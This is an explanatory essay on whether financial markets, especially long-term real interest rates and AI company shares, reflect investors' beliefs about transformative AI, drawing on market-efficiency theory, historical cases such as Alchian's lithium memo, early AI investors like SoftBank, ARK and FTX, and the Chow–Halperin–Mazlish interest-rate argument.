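# Is information about transformative AI reaching financial markets?

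## How a belief about AI could reach a market price

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would raise economic growth about tenfold or could end human life. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. With transformative AI, it would grow by about 30% a year and double in less than three years. The 30% threshold comes from a 2021 study by the researcher Tom Davidson. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish adopted it in a January 2023 essay on what interest rates imply about the arrival of such AI. An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when it will arrive.

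Transformative AI would affect the value of companies and loans more than almost any other event, so if investors expected it soon, some prices should look very different. Whether they do depends on how far that belief has spread from the few people who held it early to the investors whose trades set prices. Economists call this process information diffusion. Once a price reflects a piece of information, the information is "priced in", and trading on it earns no extra return.

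A share is part-ownership of a company, and its price depends on the profits buyers expect the company to pay out, many of them ten or twenty years away. A bond is a tradable loan, usually with fixed payments on fixed dates. Its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until the borrower repays. An investor who pays $95 for a bond that repays $100 in a year earns 5.3%. If the price drops to $90, the next buyer earns 11.1%, so yields rise when bond prices fall. Traders measure changes in yields in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

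A real interest rate is an interest rate minus inflation. A bond that yields 5% while prices rise by 3% pays about 2% in real terms. The US government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yield is a real interest rate that anyone can look up. People who expect AI to make them far richer soon, or to kill them, have little reason to save, and either belief would push real rates up. Share prices are harder to interpret because the same beliefs could push them in either direction.

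### Whose opinion a price reflects

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices reflect all available information. Halperin illustrated the reasoning with General Motors in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. Someone who knew that the company would make very high profits next year, and saw no sign of it in the share price, would buy shares at once, pushing the price up. Economists mostly test a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which prices reflect all public information. The stronger version also covers secrets.

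A belief about AI can reach a market price without most people being well informed. Suppose a company has 100 shares and 1,000 people might each own one. If those people are ranked by the most they would pay, the price settles at about the hundredth person's figure. That person, who is on the edge between buying and selling, is called the marginal investor. The other 900 think the share is worth less than its price, but their opinions don't affect the price while they stay out of the market.

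The same number of people changing their minds about AI can move a price a great deal or not at all, depending on whether they already own the share. If 60 of the existing owners hear about transformative AI and triple their estimate of the share's value, the price stays the same because they already own their share. If 60 outsiders hear the same thing and want to buy, the price has to rise until 60 of the existing owners would rather sell.

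Real investors can buy more than one share, so a view's influence on the price depends on its holders' wealth rather than their number. As a rough approximation, Chow and colleagues describe an asset price as an average of investors' views weighted by their wealth. On that description, a fund with $10 billion has ten times as much influence as a million savers with $1,000 each. A poll showing that most people expect enormous changes from AI, or that most have never thought about it, is therefore weak evidence about prices.

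Before a belief is priced in, investors have to hear it, some of them have to put money behind it, and the price has to move as far as the belief implies. Each of these steps can happen without the next. A fund manager may read about AI timelines for years without changing the portfolio, and a small fund may bet everything on them without moving the price of US government bonds, because that market is worth tens of trillions of dollars.

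There are three possible explanations for a price that has not moved. Investors may not know the argument. They may know it but disagree, because they think transformative AI is unlikely or far off. Or they may agree, but the price doesn't reflect it because they have too little money behind the belief or because the belief has no clear effect on that asset. Extinction is the extreme case, since no one would be alive to collect on a correct bet. Chow and colleagues point out that a high share price for a chipmaker could only reflect hopes for AI that goes well.

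Market prices are evidence against short timelines only if investors have heard the argument for them and disagree. Prices alone cannot show whether investors disagree or have not heard the argument, so one also needs surveys of what they believe and records of what they hold. Asked in a 2025 interview whether Wall Street had heard the arguments, Halperin said that the information was spreading fairly quickly but had not finished spreading, and that he had seen no definitive survey.

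### Why true information can spread slowly

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) describes a fundamental problem with the efficient market hypothesis. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody could earn back the cost of finding it out. Nobody would then gather information, so prices would have none to reflect.

In their model an asset's return has two parts. Anyone can learn one part, θ, by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn the other. Traders who pay buy more of the asset when θ is high relative to the price, and less when the remaining risk is large. Everyone else watches the price and tries to work out θ from it. They succeed only partly, because the price also moves when the supply of the asset changes for unrelated reasons, which Grossman and Stiglitz call noise. Traders go on buying information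 until those who pay for it end up no better off than those who do not. At that point the share of the variation in θ that the price leaves unexplained is

1 − ρ² = (e²ᵃᶜ − 1) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the price and θ, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the knowable part divided by the variance of the unknowable part. Take n = 1, so that half of the variation in the return is knowable, and ac = 0.1. The price then misses 22% of what informed traders know. Double the cost and it misses 49%. Noise does not appear in the formula, which is surprising at first: more noise makes it more profitable to be informed, so more traders pay, until the price is exactly as informative as before.

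Most of the arguments about transformative AI have been free to read on the internet for years, but it takes hours to read them and judge whether they are any good. Halperin said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that someone who spends all day on AI papers and online discussion should therefore expect some excess return as pay for the work. Early profits from an AI bet are thus compatible with a market that works about as well as a market can.

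Investors who know the truth may also be unable to trade on it. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies arbitrage, the trading by which informed investors push a wrong price back towards the right one. In practice, a small number of specialists do this with other people's money, although in textbooks it needs no capital and carries no risk. The specialists' clients do not understand the trades and see only the results.

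Suppose a fund puts all of its $100 million into an underpriced asset, which then falls another 20%. The asset is now a better buy, since its value has not changed. But the fund is down to $80 million, and clients who take the loss as a sign of incompetence may withdraw another $20 million. That leaves the manager with $60 million when the opportunity is best, and the manager may have to sell while the price is falling. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of US commercial bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Many value investors bought as prices fell, lost most of their clients' money when prices kept falling, and had left the market before prices recovered. A manager who foresees this will invest less from the start.

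Even a large mispricing can be a rather ordinary investment if it takes many years to correct. If a trader is certain that an asset is worth twice its price, and the price corrects within a year, the trader doubles the money. If the correction takes ten years, the trader earns only about 7% a year on top of the asset's ordinary return, and if it takes twenty, 3.5%. Holding costs reduce this further. If borrowing the money costs three percentage points a year more than the asset ordinarily returns, the 7% falls to about 4%. A trader who thinks the correction has only an even chance of ever happening expects an extra return of about 4% a year over ten years, before any costs.

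Halperin sees the same thing in betting markets on US presidential elections, where people with no hope of winning can be overpriced four years ahead because betting against them ties up money until the election.

Shleifer and Vishny expected arbitrage to work best in bond and currency markets, partly because a trader can compare one bond with another that makes nearly identical payments. This is little help to a trader betting that interest rates as a whole are too low, because there is no near-identical asset to compare them with. Shleifer and Vishny also thought investors understand new anomalies "very slowly" and act on them only long after publication.

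Brav, Heaton and Li (2010), in *The limits of the limits of arbitrage*, tested whether limits to arbitrage explain the mispricing of shares. They sorted companies by how much their share prices move for company-specific reasons, which makes arbitrage riskier, and checked whether mispricing was worse where those movements were larger. It was worse for overpriced shares, but they found no support for the theory among underpriced shares. This counts against limits to arbitrage as the reason an AI company's shares would stay underpriced. If real interest rates are too low, however, bonds are overpriced. The theory held for overpriced shares, but the study did not test bonds.

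A simpler reason for delay is that people hear news at different times. In *A Unified Theory of Underreaction, Momentum Trading, and Overreaction in Asset Markets*, Hong and Stein (1999) split each piece of news into fragments that pass from one group of investors to the next. With five groups, news worth $10 a share adds $2 to the price in each of five periods. The result depends on the strong assumption that these investors study the news but draw no conclusions from the price. If they did, everyone else would learn of the news from the first price move, and the price could adjust at once.

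Hong and Stein then add traders who ignore the news and buy whatever has just gone up. These traders speed up the early rise. But they cannot tell whether a rise comes from new information or from other trend-followers, so they keep buying and push the price past its proper value before it falls back. A long climb in the shares of AI companies could therefore come from an idea spreading among investors, or from people buying because the shares have climbed. In this model, the spread of the idea causes the trend-following.

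Investors also seem to neglect information about the distant future. DellaVigna and Pollet (2007), in *Demographics and Industry Returns*, tested this with products such as toys, bicycles, beer, life insurance and nursing homes. Each sells mainly to people of certain ages, so the number of births today, which investors can look up, fixes much of the future demand. Forecast changes in demand five to ten years ahead predicted an industry's share returns over the coming year, which they would not have done if prices already reflected them. In the working-paper version, *Attention, Demographics, and the Stock Market*, one extra percentage point of yearly demand growth went with an abnormal return of 5 to 10 percentage points a year. Changes less than five years ahead did not predict returns, as one would expect if investors had already taken them into account. A trading strategy built on the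 pattern earned 5 to 7% a year after adjusting for risk.

If investors treated AI the same way, a price would move when the expected arrival came within about five years, however long ago someone had published the argument. Neglect is the obvious explanation for the demographic result, because nobody doubts how old this year's babies will be in ten years. The comparison with AI is weaker because many informed people doubt short timelines, and an outside observer can't tell doubt from neglect.

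### Lithium and EntreMed

The most famous case of a share price revealing a secret dates from the early 1950s. Armen Alchian was an economist at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US military, and his colleagues in physics would not tell him which metal fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. He looked up which companies produced the candidates, among them lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and followed their share prices. Lithium Corporation of America's rose sharply. He circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and RAND had him withdraw it within days. He had correctly identified lithium, and on 1 March 1954 the United States tested its first lithium-fuelled hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo.

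Alchian's memorandum no longer exists. Decades later, he recalled the share price rising from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, found a slower rise in the prices printed in the *Wall Street Journal*. The shares hit a low of $3.50 in September, ended the year at $5.125 and stood at $8.875 on the last trading day before the test. They reached $13.125 on 23 March 1954, three weeks after the test. Over all of 1954 they returned 461%, compared with 61 to 64% for the three rival producers that Newhard tracked.

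Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, asked whether the rise in late 1953, when Alchian was looking, was more than chance. Struby used an event study, which tests whether prices move unusually around a given kind of news. Struby took the average weekly return from January to July 1953 as normal, subtracted it from the returns in the following months and added up the differences. Lithium Corporation's shares gained over 20% between August and December, and the abnormal part of that gain became statistically significant in mid-November. The finding is fragile, because it weakens if the normal period ends in June. When Struby also included the months after the test in the normal period, nothing was statistically significant until late March 1954. Every event study has this difficulty, because its results depend on the model of normal returns it uses.

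Investors also had public reasons to buy. On 30 November 1953 the company reported nine-month profits of $113,071, up from $16,446 a year earlier. *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs. On 28 January 1954, a month before the test, the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb" and named Lithium Corporation among its producers. Newhard reads the rise as secret knowledge gradually leaking into the price, and some of it may have been. But the records are equally consistent with investors reading the newspapers and noticing a growing business. Either way, the price held information that Alchian lacked. He could extract it because he had a short list of possible answers and a small company whose fortunes depended on one of them.

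The case of EntreMed, a small Maryland biotechnology company, fits awkwardly with this. On Sunday 3 May 1998 the *New York Times* ran an article about the company's cancer drugs, which had worked in mice. On Monday, according to CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998), the shares rose from about $12 to as high as $85 and closed near $52, a gain of 330% that added $509 million to the company's market value. Other biotechnology shares also rose. Experts warned that the drugs might fail in humans and that a commercial version could be more than a decade away.

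CNNfn described the result in mice as news, although it was over five months old. *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (Huberman and Regev, 2001) showed that *Nature* had published it the previous November and that newspapers, including the *Times*, had covered it then. The shares still closed above $30 in each of the three weeks after the second article, so a single day of confusion doesn't fully explain the jump.

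Either the price in April was far too low, even though the information was already in print, or the price in May was far too high. Under the efficient market hypothesis, the two prices cannot both be right. This makes it hard to tell from share prices when information about AI became public. When AI shares jump on the day of a prominent article, the jump shows when investors paid attention, but the information they reacted to may have been public for months.

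## Investors who expected transformative AI before ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast in 2025, the economist Halperin recalled that two or three years earlier there had been "very few people thinking about" transformative AI in the financial industry. At least three of the exceptions controlled billions of dollars: Masayoshi Son, who founded the Japanese technology investor SoftBank; Cathie Wood, who runs the American fund manager ARK Invest; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. All three bought shares that later rose enormously because of AI, but each had sold or lost a large holding before most of the rise.

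### SoftBank

SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son told shareholders in June 2016 that "the singularity is coming" (Murray 2016, *SoftBank's Search for Singularity*). He meant the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, which he expected within this century. That October, he shortened his estimate to 30 years and called the singularity his "biggest long-term thesis" in a question-and-answer session that GamesBeat published as *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son explains why a $100 billion fund isn't enough*. He didn't specify a growth rate, so his idea is less precise than transformative AI.

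In July 2016 SoftBank agreed to buy Arm, a British company that designs the processors in most smartphones, at 40% above its last share price. The purchase closed on 5 September for about $31.0 billion, according to SoftBank (2016). Son saw Arm as central to the coming revolution, but he also wanted it for the "internet of things", meaning chips in cars and household devices, which does not depend on superintelligence. Newsio (2025) put Arm's value at more than $145 billion in August 2025, a gain of about 19% a year since the purchase. SoftBank nearly missed most of that gain, because in September 2020 it agreed to sell Arm to the chip designer Nvidia for up to $40 billion. It kept Arm only because the deal collapsed after regulators objected.

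Most large AI models are trained on Nvidia's chips. SoftBank paid $2,834 million for Nvidia shares in December 2016, according to its *Consolidated Financial Report For the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2019* (2019). The Japan Times (2017) reported the following May that SoftBank was Nvidia's fourth-largest shareholder. A stake of 4.9%, just below the US disclosure threshold, would have been worth about $4 billion.

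SoftBank moved its Nvidia shares into its Vision Fund, which raised most of its money from outside investors. The fund borrowed against the shares and protected their value with a collar, a set of contracts that limits both losses and gains. For a share trading at $100, a collar might guarantee a sale price of at least $90 in exchange for giving up any gain above $120. The collar was sensible risk management, but an investor who expected Nvidia's value to multiply would not have wanted to limit the gains.

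Nvidia's shares fell from $292 to $153 in late 2018, when cryptocurrency miners stopped buying its chips (Fortune, 2019). The Vision Fund disposed of its whole stake in January 2019. SoftBank put the total gain at $2,915 million, half of it from the collar, which meant it had roughly doubled its money in two years. By June 2024 the same stake would have been worth about $160 billion, or 56 times what SoftBank paid. Son told shareholders that month that "the fish that got away was big" (Hetzner, 2024).

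Hetzner attributes the sale to a price fall that threatened the fund's performance. The sale resembles the early selling that Shleifer and Vishny described, in which managers of other people's money give up a good position after a loss. The match is imperfect because the Vision Fund was due to run until at least 2029, so its investors could not simply withdraw their money. But SoftBank was thinking about raising more money, and a large loss on a well-known share would presumably have made that harder.

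SoftBank bought Nvidia shares again in 2020 and later sold those too, for $5.83 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Sells Nvidia Stake for $5.8 Billion to Fund AI Bets* (2025). Its finance chief suggested that it needed cash to invest more than $30 billion in OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), so this second sale moved money from one AI investment to another.

### ARK Invest

Wood's forecast was far more definite than Son's. On 22 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, she wrote on Twitter that breakthroughs in artificial general intelligence (AGI) could raise economic growth from 3–5% a year to 30–50% a year within 6 to 12 years. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The Deep Dive reproduced the tweet and treated it as a forecast that would prove wrong, and TipRanks reported that other users mocked it. Her reputation was low at the time because her flagship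 fund, the ARK Innovation ETF, was falling, and it lost about two thirds of its value that year.

In an interview later in 2022, Wood said that new models from OpenAI and Google had cut the projected wait for AGI from 30–50 years to 6–12. Bell (2022), in *ARK's Cathie Wood Sees 50% GDP Increase Over Next Decade*, described her forecast as a 50% rise in world output over ten years, which is only 4.1% a year. Growth of 30% a year would multiply output almost fourteen times in a decade. Whoever was responsible for the change, readers of that article would have learned that Wood expected a good decade for the economy, but they would not have learned anything about transformative AI.

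In the same interview, Wood argued that investors worried too much about inflation. She pointed out that ten-year US government bonds yielded 3%, which she took to imply economic growth of 3–4%. But a ten-year bond bought in 2022 matures in 2032, well into the period in which she thought growth might reach 30%. If she was right about AI, the yield was much too low, and she could have bet against the bond. Bell's article mentions no such bet. Chow and colleagues based their January 2023 essay on this kind of gap between bond yields and the growth that AI might bring.

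ARK Invest's published research was also milder than the tweet. In 2022, the firm forecast that AI software could be a $14 trillion market by 2030, and expected the gains to "enhance the health of labor markets" without reducing the demand for human work.

Cathie Wood first bought Nvidia in 2014 at about $4 a share, according to InvestmentNews' *Cathie Wood's Ark missed Nvidia tech rally but eyes other AI wins* (2024). Ark's flagship fund sold the last of its Nvidia shares in early January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In February, when the share price was $234, roughly 50 times the profit per share expected for the coming year, Wood called the valuation "very high" (ThinkAdvisor, 2023). By 26 May the shares had risen about 160% that year, and Nvidia's market value had grown by around $560 billion since the fund sold.

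Wood gave her reasons for selling Nvidia shares in *Cathie Wood says ARK dumped Nvidia shares before 160% surge* (Wanna and Hyde, 2023). Talk of chip shortages made her expect the industry's usual slump, and Tesla, Meta and Alphabet were designing their own chips. She wanted AI companies "that most people have not discovered yet". Some of ARK's smaller funds kept their Nvidia shares. Her reasons concern competition and the chip cycle, and are compatible with believing in AGI by 2034. Besides predicting when a technology will arrive, an investor has to know which companies will keep the profits and whether their shares are already expensive.

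ARK's clients did worse than its funds. The flagship fund returned 109% between 2014 and early 2024, yet the research firm Morningstar estimated that ARK's funds had lost investors more than $14 billion over a decade, as Fortune (2024) reported. Both figures can be true if clients invested most of their money after the fund had already risen. The flagship fund rose 316% from its low in the 2020 crash to its peak in February 2021, and clients who bought near the peak lost money in the fall that followed.

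### FTX and Anthropic

Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and counts AI among the main dangers to humanity. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund he financed, announced on the movement's online forum that it would award prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on AI. The fund put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%.

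He had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, an AI developer founded by former OpenAI employees, at a valuation of $3.4 billion, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the stake passed to its bankruptcy estate. By early 2024, the stake was about 7.8% of Anthropic, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

FTX's estate sold most of its Anthropic shares in March 2024 for $884 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* lists buyers including the trading firm Jane Street, funds run by Fidelity, and a company linked to Abu Dhabi's government, which bought nearly $500 million of the shares. Just over two months later, the estate sold the rest for more than $452 million, Bitcoinist reported. The total of about $1.3 billion was 2.7 times what FTX and its sister company Alameda had paid.

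Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion. A 7.8% stake would be worth about $75 billion at that price, although the estate's percentage would have shrunk as Anthropic issued new shares after 2024. The estate's lawyers had to repay creditors whatever they thought of AI, so the sale is weak evidence of their views. Bankman-Fried had made one of the best AI investments of the period, but it became an ordinary one because FTX's failure forced the sale.

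### Bets among forum users

Effective altruists and readers of LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the arguments about AI risk first appeared, had also been asking how to bet on transformative AI arriving soon. In January 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, made such a bet in the form of a loan. The economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky was in effect borrowing at a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, when the US government could borrow for ten years at a real rate below 1%.

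In November 2020, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked on LessWrong how he could bet on transformative AI arriving soon. An ordinary bet would not help him, because it would pay out when money may no longer be useful. He would need to get the money up front, as in Yudkowsky's bet, from a lender who trusts him to repay it. Buying shares in AI companies requires no lender, but it helps him only if the price rises while he still has time to spend the gains.

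### Why prices did not show these beliefs

Investors who expected transformative AI had bought shares, so even ten times as much money spent in the same way would have left little trace in bond yields. Their holdings were also small compared with the bond market. Arm, the first Nvidia stake, ARK's flagship fund (about $8.5 billion in 2022) and the Anthropic shares add up to roughly $43 billion, or about 0.2% of the US government's more than $20 trillion in tradable debt.

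The explanation is weak for Nvidia because SoftBank was one of the company's largest shareholders, and SoftBank's buying may well have raised the share price in 2016. The collar probably undid part of that effect, since banks that provide such contracts usually protect themselves by selling borrowed shares. In any case, within two years the price was following demand from cryptocurrency miners, and an observer could not have inferred Son's views from it.

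The evidence fits better with the other explanation, that the money went into assets whose prices could not show the belief. SoftBank paid 40% above the market price for Arm, but buyers of whole companies usually pay a premium, and once SoftBank owned every share, Arm no longer had a market price. Anthropic was private, so it had no market price either. By March 2019 the Vision Fund held 69 investments that had cost $60.1 billion, including the taxi company Uber, the hotel chain OYO and the office-rental company WeWork. Son described the fund as part of his plan for the singularity, but nobody could have deduced that from higher valuations of companies like these.

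Investors who expected transformative AI also could not bet directly on when it would arrive. In the podcast episode *Basil Halperin*, Halperin complained to Benzell and Fradkin that there is still no good long-term prediction market on the arrival of advanced AI. Long-term government bonds were the nearest substitute, and in 2020 and 2021 their real yields in the United States and Britain were below zero.

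Neither explanation would matter much if the beliefs implied only a small change in prices. Son's 30 years and the Future Fund's 20% by 2043 are much weaker claims than Wood's 6 to 12 years. Wood's forecast was public, and at least some of the people who read it dismissed it as ridiculous, although a tweet is a poor way to learn the argument. A person can also know the idea for years without acting on it. Halperin read Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* at school in the 2000s, assumed he had decades to work on other things, and changed his mind only in the summer of 2020, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3.

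Stories of early AI investors are a biased sample, because people remember the winners and the spectacular near misses. Someone who invested in the wrong AI company in 2016 and lost everything is unlikely to appear in a newspaper. Halperin made the same point about cryptocurrencies, saying that people talk about the money they made on Bitcoin but not about the coins that failed. Son lost $70 billion when internet shares crashed in 2000, even though he was right that the internet would change the world.

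Halperin made his first investment when he was about 14, putting a few hundred dollars in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that now makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. His father had read about the company in a newspaper. Halperin sold during the 2008 financial crisis, in the week the market reached its lowest point.

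## The 2023 argument from low interest rates

In January 2023, about a month after ChatGPT's release, Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish posted an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum arguing that one could infer investors' views on AI timelines from the bond market. People who expect to become rich or die soon have little reason to save, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest. If investors had expected transformative AI, long-term real rates should therefore have been high, but they were low. The essay concluded that either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or they were badly underestimating its likelihood and anyone who knew better could make a great deal of money.

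That November, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) turned the essay into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, which they have since revised. They looked at interest rates instead of share prices for several reasons. The company that builds transformative AI may be private, or a government may take its profits. Faster growth also raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits, which can cancel the benefit of larger profits. One reader of a companion post, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, replied that chipmakers' shares, at least, should do better than the average investment if investors came to expect explosive growth.

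### How expectations set interest rates

The argument uses a standard formula, which comes from a single choice: whether to spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r. The lender gets back 1 + r dollars. But the lender may be richer by then and get less out of each extra dollar, may not be alive to spend it, and would rather have it now anyway. People are indifferent between spending and lending when

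u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × (1 − d) × E[u′(C₁)]

C₀ and C₁ are what a person consumes this year and next, and u′ is the value of one extra dollar at that level of consumption. ρ is impatience, d is the chance of dying within the year, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. If the right-hand side is larger, people lend more, which pushes r down until the two sides are equal.

Economists usually assume that u′(C) = 1/C^γ, where γ measures how much people dislike having far more in one year than in another. With γ = 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If growth follows a bell curve with average g and variance v, taking logarithms of both sides gives approximately

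r = ρ + d + γg − ½γ²v

The real rate equals impatience, plus the yearly risk of death, plus growth times aversion to unequal consumption, minus a term for uncertainty. Uncertainty lowers the rate because people save to protect themselves against futures where they are poor, since a dollar is worth most to them there.

With logarithmic utility and impatience of 1%, the real interest rate is 3% if growth is certain to be 2%, and 31% if growth is certain to be 30%. Real rates never went above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues collected. Nobody is certain about AI, so a more useful calculation gives it a probability. The yields below are for a bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment of $100 in ten years, and they assume that growth and interest compound continuously.

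| What investors expect | Price today | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth for ten years | $74.08 | 3.0% |
| The same, with a one-in-five chance of 30% growth from year five | $62.92 | 4.6% |
| The same, with a one-in-five chance of extinction in year five | $59.27 | 5.2% |

Five years of 2% growth followed by five years of 30% growth would leave people consuming almost five times as much as today, compared with 1.2 times without the boom. The bond's $100 is therefore worth only about a quarter as much to them if the boom happens, and nothing if they are dead. A one-in-five chance of the boom lowers the bond's price by 15%, nearly as much as the 20% drop from a one-in-five chance of extinction.

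Uncertainty about the boom also lowers the yield. In the boom case, expected growth averages 4.8% a year over the ten years, so adding 1% for impatience would give a yield of 5.8%. The yield in the example is only 4.6% because there is a four-in-five chance that the boom doesn't come, and that is when people need the money. However fast the growth, a one-in-five chance of a boom could never raise the yield above the 5.2% of the extinction case.

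### What rates in 2022 implied

Chow and colleagues made a similar calculation over 30 years. They based their timeline on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, of when computers would become powerful enough to match the human brain. In their smoothed version, transformative AI has a 2% chance of arriving in each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. They assumed that if it arrives, it has a 15% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. Under these assumptions, the 30-year real interest rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never arrives.

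The result depends heavily on the timeline:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The predicted interest rate hardly depends on whether the AI is safe. Raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% increases the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. This is the method's main attraction, since an observer doesn't need to know whether investors expect AI to go well or badly.

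The US 30-year real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero in March. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Someone who lends £100 at that rate gets back about £30 in today's purchasing power after 50 years. It is hard to see why anyone who expected explosive growth or extinction within that time would have wanted the bond.

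Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of less than ten years, and that markets did not expect Cotra's timeline either. The first conclusion is much safer than the second. Even with no chance of transformative AI, their model gives a 30-year rate of 2.8%, 1.2 points above the actual rate. Chow and colleagues point out that this is a known fault of such simple models, and that the comparison between a world with AI and one without it still holds. But investors can observe only the actual rate, not the difference between the two worlds. The FTX Future Fund's estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 would add 1.1 points, slightly less than the model's error. The 30-year rate also rose by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. If a fifth of the world's savers had adopted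 Cotra's forecast that year, nobody could have detected the change from the yield.

In a conversation recorded on 31 March 2026, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, Halperin described the argument modestly, as a "simple gut check" on the shortest timelines (Beckworth 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*).

Others have used this argument less carefully. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites a one-year real rate of 1.2% in May 2023 as "utterly at odds with AGI being developed in the next 20 years". But a one-year bond matures before almost all of the dates on which AGI might arrive. Even on Cotra's forecast, its yield would rise by less than one percentage point. The paper also gives a 30-year rate of 1.6%, which is much better evidence.

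### Growth, death and saving in the data

The formula predicts that real rates rise when people expect faster growth. In the essay, Chow and colleagues tested this without reference to AI by comparing yields on inflation-linked bonds with later economic growth in Britain since 1985, Canada since 1991, Australia since 1995 and the United States since 1999. Higher real rates preceded faster growth. They found a similar pattern in 39 countries, with data going back as far as 1954, when neither interest rates nor growth were adjusted for inflation.

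The points on these graphs contain less information than the same number of independent points would, because 20-year periods that start a year apart share 19 years and the four economies tend to grow together. Chow and colleagues ran no statistical tests on these comparisons.

The paper's better evidence comes from surveys by Consensus Economics, a company that polls professional forecasters. The surveys asked about growth and inflation over the next ten years in 89 countries, with data covering about 30 years. Chow and colleagues used the inflation forecasts to turn ordinary bond yields into real rates, subtracted an estimate of the risk that the government would not repay, and tested whether real rates moved when growth forecasts changed. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.53 points on average, with estimates between 0.2 and 1.

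At that ratio, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates. The data can't really support extrapolating that far. In the main tests, Chow and colleagues left out cases where expected growth jumped by more than half a point between surveys, because their measure of real rates is unreliable in turbulent times. Most of the results hold when they include those cases. Expected growth also explains no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates.

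Earlier studies had often found a weak or even negative link between real rates and growth. This is partly because central banks raise short-term rates to fight inflation, which slows the economy, so high rates coincide with low growth over a year or two. Andrews and Farboodi (2025, revised July 2026) note in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the earlier studies used shorter-term rates, different measures of expected inflation, or both. They describe the 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper as finding a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth.

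Whether expected growth causes higher rates is harder to establish. In 2023 Chow and colleagues planned to test this with news about patents, which changes growth forecasts for reasons unrelated to interest rates, but they had not finished that part of the paper. By December 2024 they had written that growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher rates, in an abstract that Climateer Investing reposted in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025).

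There is no historical data on extinction risk to compare with interest rates, so for the other half of the argument Chow and colleagues looked at people who learned something about how long they would live. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In a separate experiment, Malawians who were too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them they would probably live longer than they thought. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

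These studies suggest that people save less when they expect to die sooner. They don't show that interest rates would rise, because a Malawian farmer who expects to die can still leave the farm to a child. Extinction leaves no heirs, which should make the effect stronger, but people may find it much harder to believe in than a medical diagnosis. Surveys of people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War would be more relevant, but Chow and colleagues report in the essay that such people saved less and in the 2023 paper that they saved more.

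### The trillion dollars on the table

Chow and colleagues estimated that if investors were wrong, someone who knew better could make $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone. When yields rise by one percentage point, the average US government bond loses about 4% of its value. If yields rose by three points, as Cotra's forecast implies, bondholders would lose 12%. Private investors held about $17 trillion of these bonds, so they would lose about $2 trillion. If only yields beyond ten years rose, the loss would be slightly more than half of that, which Chow and colleagues rounded down to $1 trillion.

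This figure measures how wrong prices would be. Informed traders could not collect all of it, because their selling would push bond prices down towards the proper level, and the last traders to sell would earn almost nothing. The figure also depends on the timeline. With the Future Fund's 20% chance by 2043, the same method gives about $400 billion.

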